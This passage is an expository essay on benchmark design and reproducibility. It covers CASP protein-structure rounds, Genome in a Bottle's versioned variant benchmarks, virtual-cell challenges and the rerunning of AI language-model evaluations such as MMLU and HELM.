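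CASP scores the contacts between the proteins in a complex by combining the fraction of predicted contacts that are real with the fraction of real contacts that the model predicted. If a model predicts 50 contacts and 40 of them are among the 50 in the true interface, it scores 0.8. The median score for the best models from any group was about 0.8 in 2024, slightly higher than in 2022, but the assessors thought that easier targets might explain part of the gain.

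CASP16, the 2024 round, had 110 research groups from 22 countries, more than 128,000 submissions and 101 assessed targets. The best scores for single proteins had barely improved since 2022, even though AlphaFold3 had become available as the round began. Yuan and colleagues found that at least one model had the right fold for every evaluation unit. Most of the remaining failures were on large proteins. Of the 21 units on which no group scored 90 or higher, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

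This saturation is unusual because the experiments have errors of their own, and the best predictions may now be as close to them as those errors allow. If two careful measurements of one protein would score 95 against each other, a prediction that scores 96 against one of them isn't necessarily closer to the protein's true structure than one that scores 95. In 2024 one assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. In another case, predictors kept modelling a loop as a helix, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the protein may take that shape some of the time.

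The figures for the best model from any group also overstate the accuracy a user can expect, because they come from picking the best model for each target after seeing the answer, which no user can do. In 2024, each group came within half a GDT_HA point of the best model on only about 20% of the units.

RNA structures were much harder to predict. CASP added them as a category in 2022, and in 2024 the category had 42 targets and two independent teams of assessors. One team used the methods of RNA-Puzzles, an older series of blind tests for RNA structures. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods, and almost every submission was poor when no related structure was available to copy from. Programs usually found the standard base pairs that hold an RNA helix together but missed the irregular ones. For one typical target, the closest model had none of the six irregular pairs in the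 experimental structure and included one false pair.

These results contradicted published claims that deep learning had solved the problem. A later blind contest on Kaggle supported the same conclusion, according to CASP. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of training data. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. An honest author could get an excellent score by testing a program on RNA molecules similar to those with known structures. The blind round was informative because some of its targets had no similar known structures.

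CASP16 also tested how well programs place small drug-like molecules in proteins. The organisers ran AlphaFold3 as a control, and it beat every group that entered, with a median error just over 1 ångström. Specialists usually count an error under 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and suggest a threshold of 1 ångström instead. About half of AlphaFold3's predictions met that stricter threshold. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were poor, and they didn't improve when entrants received the experimental structures.

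### CASP17 and its first results

After the plateau, the organisers redirected the contest towards problems that current methods handle badly. The 2026 categories include complexes of antibodies with the molecules they bind, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, molecules that switch between several shapes, and difficult proteins. Antibody complexes are hard to predict because the two molecules don't evolve together, so related sequences give few clues about where they touch. In 2024 even the best group scored poorly on three of the eight antibody targets.

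Some of these choices have weaker evidence than others. CASP17 lists membrane proteins among the "critical weaknesses" of deep learning, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions in recent rounds were as accurate for membrane proteins as for other proteins. They had only 15 membrane units from three rounds, though, so collecting more is reasonable.

CASP (2026) lists 269 registered groups and 35 RNA targets for CASP17. The assessors' results were due on the CASP website the day before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported that day in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had won several categories, including single proteins, predicting the number of chains in a complex, and antibody-type complexes. The team's system runs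 several prediction programs in parallel and picks the most promising structure.

The supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team, supplied this information. The report gives placings but no scores. A group can come first in the antibody category with inaccurate models if the other groups' models are worse, so the placings don't show whether CASP17 produced the breakthrough its organisers wanted.

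### Old targets as a benchmark

Once a round is over, its targets become an ordinary open benchmark, and anyone can test a new system on them. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on CASP16 targets in December. The agents had to predict the structures within a fixed time. They could write code, but they couldn't use other neural networks such as AlphaFold.

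With access to databases of sequences and structures, the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9. Without the databases, the best mean was 24.1. The agents came close to AlphaFold3 when the databases held a structure similar to the target, but averaged less than half of AlphaFold3's score when a search found none. They were also bad at picking the better of two of their own attempts, since the physics-based scoring tools they used to choose did barely better than chance.

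The abstract concludes that "we have totally underestimated the power" of coding agents on protein folding. A score of 56.9 without a specialised network is impressive, since it would have been competitive in many earlier rounds. But unlike the 2024 entrants, the agents did not work blind. The experimental structures of past targets are now largely public, so a database could contain the answers unless the testers removed everything released after the round. The training data for a 2026 model may also include text about these proteins.

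Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* argues that such results come mainly from memory. Ouyang tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and checked its written reasoning for signs that it was remembering a known protein. The closed-book score of 24.1 suggests that the agents don't remember most of the CASP16 structures in any useful detail, because a predicted structure with that score is usually nothing like the real protein. But the average could hide a few well-remembered targets. The low score fits OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports strong results on many protein design tasks but a clear weakness in predicting complete structures.

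Dream-Folding-Bench is fairly good evidence that agents can use related structures, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a protein whose structure is unpublished. A blind round would test that much better, and CASP's entry rules seem to allow developers to enter agents, since anyone can register a server.

### Donated structures and thin funding

CASP depends on laboratories for the protein structures it uses as answers. They have provided 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, or about 81 per round, and in return CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. A laboratory that takes part has to delay telling anyone about its structure, which puts it at a disadvantage if competitors are working on the same protein. CAPRI also depends on laboratories for its targets. In its joint round with CASP17, it told entrants that it didn't know how many targets there would be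 or of what type, because they arrive piecemeal throughout the season.

The move to harder problems makes donated targets more difficult to find. CASP now tells laboratories that a structure AlphaFold3 can predict well probably isn't a suitable target. This rule of thumb saves effort, but it handicaps AlphaFold3 in the way that Wohnig and colleagues criticised in Humanity's Last Exam. If laboratories follow it, a new program that beats AlphaFold3 on CASP17's targets may owe part of its lead to how those targets were selected.

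Funding is CASP's other weak point. NIH, its main US funder, awarded it $638,990 for fiscal year 2024, according to the grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or less than $13,000 for each target assessed in 2024. The cost is low because others pay for the experiments. The grant's project period ended on 31 May 2025, and after it lapsed CASP received a one-time gift from Google DeepMind.

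DeepMind is also a participant, and its work has probably gained more from CASP than anyone else's. CASP pays no prize money, but the 2020 result made AlphaFold2 famous, and two of its creators later shared a Nobel Prize. A donor in that position could in principle influence which problems the contest includes, but it would have trouble influencing the scores, because outside laboratories supply the answers and independent assessors judge the entries. The more practical worry is that the donor may lose interest. In August 2026, Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported that the company had dissolved the dedicated team. Moult wasn't surprised. He thought DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could clearly show success or failure, and had succeeded.

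D3R, a respected contest that ran blind challenges in drug design for some years, is no longer active. CASP has taken up part of its subject, and the drug companies Roche and Idorsia donated 228 complexes for the 2024 round. But drug designers lost a separate series of tests with its own history, and blind testing in their field now also depends on CASP's finances.

### What carries over to AI models

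Several of CASP's rules would work for language models with little change. Benchmark organisers can bar scorers from competing, require a description of methods before listing a result, and count skipped tasks as failures. But this depends on developers wanting to take part, and they might prefer to publish favourable scores on tests they run themselves. DeepMind entered CASP because success there would convince people who had no reason to trust the company. An AI benchmark would need a similar reputation before its organisers could impose unwelcome rules.

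AI evaluation can also adopt CASP's use of controls. Because every round has new targets, a higher average may only mean that the targets were easier. Assessors therefore look at how an older, publicly available program does on the new targets. Suppose such a program scores 70 in one round and 75 in the next, while the best entrant goes from 80 to 88. Easier targets could then account for about five of the eight points. In 2024 the assessors used ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold2, and found that more groups beat it than in 2022. Rerunning an older program lets assessors compare rounds without a frozen set of questions. This works because AlphaFold2's code is public and will still run after its developers have moved on, which is not true of a closed language model.

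CASP has had less success in separating the quality of a model from the skill of its users, the same problem that elicitation poses in AI evaluation. Programs like AlphaFold start from a list of related sequences, and groups compete partly by compiling better lists. In 2024 the organisers asked groups for an extra prediction made from a shared list, so that any differences would come from the programs. Too few groups took part for Yuan and colleagues to learn much. AI evaluators who want identical prompts and tools for every model should probably expect similar reluctance from developers who have spent months improving their own.

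CASP gets new questions from laboratories that would have determined the protein structures anyway, and the answers come from measurements rather than the opinion of whoever wrote the question. Most tests of language models have no such supply, so people have to write the questions and replace them when they leak. Some AI abilities do have one, since people keep reporting new software bugs, which the Konwinski Prize uses, and future events eventually show which forecasts were right. It is hard to think of an equivalent for legal reasoning or medical advice.

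Even in biology, test targets were plentiful for ordinary single proteins, which programs now predict well, but are scarce for several of the problems that remain. In 2024, CASP had only ten targets with clearly distinct alternative shapes. Only one of its drug-design targets involved searching for new classes of molecule. One group happened to get it right, but a single target provides very little evidence of the field's ability.

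Problems with hidden answers can also closely resemble solved ones. Most of the drug-design targets in 2024 were well-known proteins, and the Protein Data Bank already held similar complexes. A program could do well by imitating those complexes, even though it couldn't have copied the answers. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which performance fell dramatically on truly novel complexes. Similarly, a new question for a language model may be a small variation on thousands of old ones. CASP tries to avoid this problem by asking for targets without known relatives. AI testers would find that harder, because nobody outside the company knows what a closed model was trained on.

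Blind tests also need clear answers to score predictions against. CASP's original question suited blind testing unusually well because most single proteins have one main shape. When a molecule has several, a predicted shape that matches none of the measured ones may be wrong, or it may be a real shape that the experiment missed. Similarly, in CAFA, the protein-function contest that Bigler lists among those CASP inspired, a correct prediction can count as an error if no laboratory has tested it yet. Many questions people ask language models have answers that are at least as unclear.

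CASP's two-year cycle suited a field whose methods changed slowly. AI developers release models every few months, so an agent that entered the next round in 2028 might be obsolete before the assessors finished scoring it.

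## Versioned reference data in genomics and cell biology

Any two people's DNA differs at millions of positions, and doctors sequence patients' genomes to find the few differences that cause disease. Sequencing machines produce fragments called reads. A program called a variant caller compares the reads with a standard reference genome and lists the differences. To test a caller, a laboratory needs DNA whose differences from the reference genome are already known.

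Genome in a Bottle (GIAB), a consortium hosted by NIST, supplies such DNA. It grew out of meetings in 2011 and 2012, and NIST now offers reference data on seven people: a woman from Utah and two families of mother, father and son, one Ashkenazi Jewish and one Han Chinese. Laboratories can buy cells from all seven and, for five of them, DNA from a single large batch, then sequence the material on their own machines. GIAB publishes a numbered list of each person's variants, along with a map of the regions where it considers the list reliable, because some repetitive stretches of DNA are still too hard to read accurately. Variants that a caller reports outside those regions don't affect its score. AI benchmarks seldom have a similar map and usually score every item, including those with doubtful answers.

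### Counting errors the same way

Comparing two lists of variants is difficult because the same variant can be recorded in different ways. If a person lacks one A in a run of five, one program may record that the first A is missing and another that the last one is. A simple comparison of the two files would count one missed variant and one false one. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international group that sets standards for genomic data, therefore recommends a shared program, hap.py, which recognises different descriptions of the same DNA.

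Within the trusted regions, hap.py counts true positives (TP), which appear in both lists, false positives (FP), which only the caller reported, and false negatives (FN), which the caller missed. *Benchmarking workflows to assess performance and suitability of germline variant calling pipelines* gives its two main measures as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

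A third measure, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. If the benchmark lists 10,000 variants and a caller reports 9,950, of which 9,900 are right, its precision is 99.5%, its recall 99% and its F1 99.2%.

An overall score can hide large differences, so GIAB and GA4GH also publish files that divide the genome into types of region. *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2* (Olson, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) compared a long-read variant caller with a short-read one. Their F1 scores for single-letter variants were almost equal, at 99.64% and 99.57%, but their performance differed more than a hundredfold in some types of region. The long-read caller did better in regions with near-copies elsewhere in the genome, and the short-read caller did better in short repeats. A hospital interested in one particular gene could easily choose the wrong caller if it relied on the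 overall scores.

A common score is also easy to optimise. *doepipeline*, a method for automatically tuning the settings of other programs, used hap.py's F1 score as its objective. This is acceptable as long as the final test uses a different genome.

### One method scored on two versions

Suppose a variant caller finds 9,900 of the 10,000 variants in a benchmark, a recall of 99%. A new version of the benchmark adds 200 variants from hard regions, and the caller misses 80 of them. It now finds 10,020 of 10,200, so its recall falls to 98.2% although the program is unchanged. A second caller found only 9,880 of the original variants but misses just 10 of the new ones. Its recall goes from 98.8% to 98.7%, which puts it ahead of the first. Anyone who compared the first caller's old score with the second's new one would still think the first was better.

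Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, measured this effect by scoring a standard short-read set of variant calls for HG002, the son in the Ashkenazi family, against versions 3.3.2 and 4.2.1 of the benchmark. The number of missed single-letter variants rose about 8.5-fold, from 1,960 to 16,615. But each version lists more than three million such variants, so recall fell only from about 99.9% to 99.5%. Someone promoting a new caller or defending an old one could quote whichever figure helped their case.

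The increase also depends on whether a laboratory keeps the findings that callers flag as doubtful. The figure of 8.5 counts those as found. If a laboratory discards them, as cautious ones do, misses rise only 1.6-fold between versions, from 112,403 to 183,568. False positives rose from 13,788 to 25,328 with the doubtful findings kept, but fell from 2,370 to 1,539 with them discarded. Wagner and colleagues think the fall came from removing regions that the old version had wrongly included, where HG002 probably has extra copies of some DNA or other large rearrangements.

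So a new version can correct or remove old material as well as add harder material. Researchers checked 60 apparent false positives from an accurate long-read method, scored against version 3.3.2, and found that 20 were probably errors in the benchmark. Version 4.2.1 corrected or removed all 20. It also increased coverage of *PMS2*, a medically important DNA-repair gene that is easily confused with a near-copy elsewhere in the genome, from 26% to 86%. It dropped *KIR2DL1*, which the old version partly covered, because the number of copies in that region varies from person to person.

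The benchmark's coverage has grown with each version. *Unraveling the hidden complexity of cancer through long-read sequencing* reports that the first version, from 2014, covered about 77% of the non-sex chromosomes. On the same reference genome, version 3.3.2 covered 87.8% and version 4.2.1 covered 94.1%.

Before an official release, GIAB asks outside experts to compare their own callers with a draft and examine a random sample of the disagreements. The draft passes if the caller is wrong in at least half of the sampled disagreements. For version 4.1, the draft that became 4.2.1 after small improvements, the experts found the benchmark correct in 96% of the cases they examined in regions it already covered and 91% in newly added regions. This result is more convincing because the experts were judging callers they had developed or run themselves, and so had reason to blame the benchmark.

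### The precisionFDA challenges

The US Food and Drug Administration runs precisionFDA, an online platform for testing genomics methods. Its first Truth Challenge, in 2016, gave entrants short reads from two GIAB samples. GIAB had already published the correct variants for one sample but not for the other, HG002, so the challenge was the first blind test of callers for inherited variants.

Twenty teams submitted 64 sets of calls to the second challenge in 2020. HG002's answers were public by then, so the organisers ranked entries on his parents' genomes. Olson and colleagues call the parents' samples only "semi-blinded", because older answers for the easier parts of their genomes were already available and HG002 shares variants with both of them.

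The organisers also scored the 2016 winners' original calls against version 4.2. The calls' error rates for single-letter variants were up to ten times higher than on the version used in 2016. Several 2020 entries that used only short reads beat them on version 4.2, despite having less data (each position was covered about 35 times, compared with 50). This is fairly good evidence that variant callers had improved, which the published scores from the two contests could not have provided. The comparison is imperfect because the 2016 calls were for the son and the 2020 calls were for the parents, and the two sets of calls used different reference genomes.

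Olson and colleagues then checked for overfitting by dividing each caller's error rate on the parents by its error rate on the son, whose answers developers could train on. A ratio well above 1 may indicate overfitting. The median for short-read entries was 1.06. The best-performing entries, which relied on machine learning and newer kinds of data, had higher ratios, and Olson and colleagues conclude that there was probably some overfitting. Other factors also affect the ratio. Entries that used only Oxford Nanopore reads scored better on the parents than on the son, probably because the organisers had supplied nearly twice as much data for the parents.

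Many of the methods can't easily be rerun. The organisers didn't require reproducible code because they feared that fewer teams would enter, and only 15 of the 20 teams described their methods for the paper.

### The newest version

The best variant callers now have F1 scores close to 0.999 on GIAB's established benchmarks, which leaves little room for improvement. Much of the remaining difficulty is in DNA that the benchmarks leave out. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) replaced the list of variants with an assembly of HG002's genome in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*. The assembly includes both copies of every chromosome, one from each parent, with gaps only in some highly repetitive arrays. They estimate that it has about one error per eight million letters, and they detected no errors in 99.4% of the genome.

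Their assembly adds 701 million letters of non-sex chromosomes that version 4.2.1 lacks, as well as both sex chromosomes. Wagner and colleagues could still report 94% coverage for version 4.2.1 because they measured it against a reference genome that is itself incomplete. Outside the duplicated regions, the assembly and version 4.2.1 disagreed on only 219 variants where both were reliable, and nearly all of those were mistakes in version 4.2.1.

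Hansen and colleagues also checked an older assembly of HG002 in both ways. Comparing it with the complete genome revealed 66,544 errors, but only 30,505 were in regions that a list of variants could assess, so the list would have missed more than half. The complete genome has had several public releases. The last digit of its archive identifier changes with each archived release, so a paper can cite the exact release used. But The Pathologist's *A Closer Look at the Complete Genome* (2026) notes that there are no standard metrics yet for using this kind of benchmark in the clinic.

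GIAB is deriving version 5.0 from the assembly for laboratories that still want a variant list. A draft has about 3.6 million single-letter variants and 950,000 small insertions and deletions, compared with about 526,000 insertions and deletions in version 4.2.1, not counting the sex chromosomes. In November 2024, Olson asked outsiders to test an early draft (*Q100 Variant Benchmarkset External Evaluation*, 2024). When a US government shutdown later furloughed the NIST team, GIAB asked volunteers to keep checking drafts. DNAnexus' *Genome in a Bottle (GIAB)*, a guide for users of a commercial platform, says that version 5.0q has replaced 4.2.1 for HG002 but still labels it a draft. Version 4.2.1 remains current for the other six people.

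Researchers are therefore using two versions at once. In 2026, *HPRC2* reported results on version 5.0, *CBIcall* and *vardictcpp* reported on 4.2.1, and *Minimizing reference bias with an imputed personalized reference* used both 4.2.1 and an assembly-based list. During a changeover, reporting on both is the most useful choice because it lets readers relate old results to new ones.

Even when two papers cite the same version, a reader needs to know the regions tested and the filter applied before comparing their scores. *CBIcall* gives an F1 of about 99.1% for single-letter variants across the whole genome. *vardictcpp* gives 98.5%, but only for the gene-coding regions of one chromosome, with 2,443 variants in total. *CBIcall*'s score drops to 94.9% if it includes only the calls that passed its filter.

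NIST's website marks versions 2.19 and 3.3.2 as deprecated. Most AI benchmarks have no such labels. The upkeep is laborious, and Genome Informatics' *The Q100 preprint!*, from the team behind the new assembly, calls building benchmarks "hard, unglamorous work".

### What a physical sample adds

If two experts disagree about one of HG002's variants, someone can measure his DNA again by another method. Wagner and colleagues did this for difficult genes with Sanger sequencing, an older and very accurate technique, which confirmed 1,516 variants and contradicted five. Accurate long reads weren't available when GIAB made its first list, but GIAB later used them on the same person's DNA to correct old answers in version 4.2.1. When experts disagree about a written exam question, there is often nothing to measure. They can consult other experts or look for a published source, but those experts and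 sources may share the question writer's mistake.

A laboratory can also put a physical DNA sample through its own machines and find errors that arise before the variant caller runs. Families provide a further check, because a child inherits each variant from a parent unless a new mutation has occurred. In the Ashkenazi family, only 2,502 of almost five million variants in version 4.2.1 did not fit this pattern of inheritance, and more than half of those could be real mutations. This check does not require knowing the right answers beforehand. Some written questions can also be checked without a known answer, since a computer can verify a mathematical proof or run a program.

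The sample can change, however. GIAB's DNA comes from cells grown in culture, and in a batch that NIST examined, 18% of the sampled cells had twice the normal number of chromosomes. Some immune genes had also rearranged, as they naturally do in that type of cell. Using a single large batch of DNA reduces this problem, but the batch will eventually run out. A physical sample also doesn't prevent contamination, because the answers for HG002 are public and developers train on them. And because the benchmark covers only seven people from a few ancestries, its results can't show how well a variant caller works for everyone.

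GIAB is now extending the approach to cancer. In May 2026, it announced draft lists of the mutations in a pancreatic tumour cell line and asked for feedback on them (GIAB, 2026).

### Benchmarks for models of cells

Cell biology has no reference as settled as HG002. Several groups want to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or the loss of a gene. To see which genes are active in a single cell, researchers normally have to destroy it, so they can't measure the same cell before and after a change. Instead, they compare groups of treated and untreated cells, and the results vary with the laboratory, the equipment and the batch.

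In 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, published the conclusions of a workshop on these problems. *Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology* (Fahsbender, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) recommends versioned code, several metrics for each task, test data that developers can't train on, and a clear way to retire outdated benchmarks. *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress* (Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues, 2025), a short set of principles, adds strong baselines, permanent identifiers and long-term upkeep. GIAB already does much of what both papers recommend. But GIAB had one well-defined question and a government institute to maintain the answers, while a benchmark for virtual cells has to cover many questions, and biologists don't agree on which matter most.

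Biohub, the initiative's research organisation, then released a suite of benchmarks. *Accelerating AI in biology with community-driven benchmarks* reports that researchers were spending three weeks on evaluation software for tasks that should take three hours, and that one model could get different scores in different laboratories because each had written its code differently. The first release covers six tasks, including grouping similar cells and predicting the effects of genetic changes, with several metrics for each. Anyone can run the tests with the open software package cz-benchmarks, which should remove many accidental differences between laboratories. The suite does less to prevent contamination, because Biohub was still only planning held-out data when it announced the suite.

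Fahsbender and colleagues cite the Open Problems in Single-Cell Analysis project as a model for packaging code so that others can run it. Open Problems compares methods on shared tasks and includes deliberately bad controls, such as random output, and ideal ones, such as the true answer. These controls help readers interpret scores. For example, if random output scores 0.55, a method that scores 0.6 has done poorly, regardless of its rank on the leaderboard.

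The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, launched the Virtual Cell Challenge in June 2025. Entrants predict how silencing a gene changes the activity of other genes in human embryonic stem cells. According to Chen, the organisers silenced 300 genes and divided the results into sets of 150 genes for training, 50 for a live leaderboard and 100 kept hidden for the final ranking. The hidden set protects against entrants tuning their models to the leaderboard, but not against weaknesses in the metrics, because the same metrics apply to all three sets. Entrants didn't have to submit their code, so outsiders may not be able to tell how a team got its score.

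One of the challenge's metrics, the perturbation discrimination score, checks whether the predicted effect of silencing a gene is closer to that gene's true effect than to the effects of silencing other genes. In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the score depends heavily on how large the predicted effects are. An entrant could therefore gain points by multiplying every prediction by the right number, without learning anything new about the genes. Using several metrics helps, because exaggerated predictions should do badly on a measure of average error, but only if the loss on that measure outweighs the gain on the discrimination score.

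### Simple baselines for gene perturbations

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) reported the most awkward result for virtual cells in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They compared very simple methods with seven deep-learning models, five of which were foundation models already trained on data from large numbers of cells. In one test, the models could learn from the effects of boosting 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, and then had to predict the effects of boosting another 62 pairs.

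The baseline added the two single-gene effects together. If boosting gene A raises a third gene's activity by 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, and boosting gene B raises it by 0.3, the baseline predicts 0.7 for the pair. It needs no training on pairs and can't represent any interaction between A and B. None of the seven models beat it. In a second test, on single genes that the models hadn't seen perturbed, no deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction of the average effect of the genes in the training data.

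Miller and colleagues (2025) dispute the wider conclusion in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that common metrics can't separate good predictions from uninformative ones, and that deep models beat uninformative baselines on better metrics. The objection is reasonable because most genes barely respond when one other gene changes, so a method that always predicts the average can have a small error while missing what a biologist wants to know. But the additive and linear models use real information about the genes, which makes them harder to beat than an uninformative baseline, so the rebuttal is weaker against them than against the average.

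These baselines take almost no compute to run, so benchmark organisers could rerun them on every new version, as CASP's assessors do with an older program. If they had done so from the start, developers would have learned much earlier that models with millions of parameters performed worse than simple addition.

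## What happens when AI evaluations are repeated

Researchers can check an AI benchmark score by rerunning the test on the same model or by rebuilding the test with new questions collected by the original method. If the score changes in a rerun, the cause must be the software, the settings or chance. A rebuilt test checks whether the score holds beyond the original questions, but a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder.

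### One model, two MMLU scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, noticed that LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the leaderboard's team ran a group of models through three harnesses to find out why. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% in Stanford's HELM and 63.6% with the code from MMLU's creators, but 48.8% in EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

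All three harnesses used the same questions with slightly different prompts, but the more important difference was probably how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. MMLU's original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and picked the most likely one. HELM had the model write its answer and gave credit only for the correct letter. If the correct answer was B, but the model's most likely next token was "The", with B second, the original code gave it a point and HELM didn't. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including the text after each letter, so the wording of the options could affect the result.

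The choice of harness also changed the ranking. LLaMA 65B was 6.6 points ahead of Falcon-40B in HELM but 3.9 points behind it in EleutherAI's harness. No fixed correction could have converted one set of scores into the other, because some weak models scored higher in EleutherAI's harness than in HELM. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, went from 25.6%, about what guessing would give, to 33.3%.

EleutherAI's contributors then changed their harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard. MMLU's questions stayed the same, but leaderboard scores from before and after the change aren't comparable.

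One remedy is for a single organisation to test every developer's models. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) did this for the major models of the time, using the same five worked examples per subject and the same prompts for every model except Claude. It published all the prompts and answers and compared its scores with those the developers had reported. In such a study, differences between harnesses can't explain a gap between two models' scores, although a shared prompt may still suit one model better.

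Agents' scores depend even more on the software around them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compares results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% when run in one program, Claude Code, and 42.2% in another, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent. The newer model was 36 points ahead in Claude Code but 9 points behind in CORE-Agent.

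### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues also reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They compared their results with Stanford's published records question by question, which can reveal problems that an average would hide.

The results of the two runs on Entity-Matching, in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item, couldn't be compared at all. Both runs had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but none of the questions were the same. HELM uses a fixed random seed to pick questions from a table, so that everyone should get the same ones. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, ordered the table's rows differently, so the same seed picked different rows. Anyone who compared only the two averages could easily have missed this.

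The largest mismatch among the comparisons that worked was for Pythia on a natural-language reasoning test. Stanford's records contained empty answers, which scored zero, because the model began each answer with a line break and HELM's settings cut off the text at the first line break. The new run served the model with different software, and its answers earned a few points, so the published zero came partly from the set-up.

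On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched for each model. The settings for this test make the model's answers partly random, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right on any run, two runs give the same score with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For *p* = 0.04, the expected match rate is 92.3%, so a match rate of 92% can occur even if nothing has gone wrong. The average scores may barely differ, because questions answered correctly only in the first run can be offset by questions answered correctly only in the second. The calculation is only approximate here because Stanford's files had one answer per question and the new run had five.

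IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article about the project, reports that the results mostly matched and that the team traced the differences to procedural defects. However, some differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether they came from the serving software, the numerical precision or something else. The conditions were also favourable, because the models were open and every answer was publicly recorded. An outsider who gets a different score from a closed model has much less information to explain the difference.

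Another set of mismatches came from a unit of measurement. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, software adds up the model's prediction losses *L* over the whole text, divides by the text's length *N*, and takes the exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Perplexity is averaged over the length of a text, which researchers measure in tokens, words or bytes, often without reporting which. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. People often use perplexity to check how much compressing a model has damaged it. If a researcher took the per-word figure of 8.79 for the original model from one paper and a per-token figure of 6 for a compressed copy from another, compression would seem to have improved the model.

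The unit also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times Llama's per word. The figures imply that Llama splits this text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT into 1.05, so Llama's total loss is divided among more tokens.

### A shared record of results

Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever, a public database of evaluation results, to make such differences easier to find. In May 2026 it held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, many of which are variations on popular ones. The results came in 31 formats.

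Each record follows a schema, a fixed list of fields covering who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score (for example, whether lower is better). An optional second file contains every question, answer and score. Conversion programs fill in the fields from the logs of HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

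Most of the fields needed to rerun a test were usually empty. With each of the 31 formats weighted equally, 100% of records named the model and 96% gave the source of the data, but only 27% named the platform that ran the model and 23% gave the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. The number of parameters and the licence each appeared in 3%. With each result weighted equally, the platform was missing from about 98%, because the largest sources had the least detail.

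IBM Research writes that model providers named the platform 2% of the time and disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one is averaged over results and the other over formats. Over 70% of the records came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so the providers aren't solely to blame for the missing details.

The database accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing. A stricter rule would have excluded most existing results, but under this one analysts have to filter out the records they can't use.

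Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a link to its replacement. If a record is based on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason, but keep it so that other researchers can repeat analyses that used it. The database keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each labelled with its evaluation harness. The maintainers won't rule on which of two valid runs is right. They had faced no disputes over data when they wrote these rules, so their procedure for handling disputes was untested.

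Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all these evaluations would cost between $4,100 and $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the model. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark and about 20 tokens per answer. Current models often write thousands of tokens before answering, so reproducing a similar collection of their results would cost far more.

### Reimplementing published tests

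Inspect Evals is a collection of published tests that volunteers and staff have rewritten to run in Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of maintaining the collection, when it held more than 70 tests. The main difficulty was that the papers describing the tests left out details and the original code contained bugs.

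Before accepting a new version of a test, the maintainers run leading models on part of it and check that the scores are within 5% of the published ones. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the original paper didn't give the temperature or the exact model. They also read the logs to check that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, because any agent may score zero if a tool is broken.

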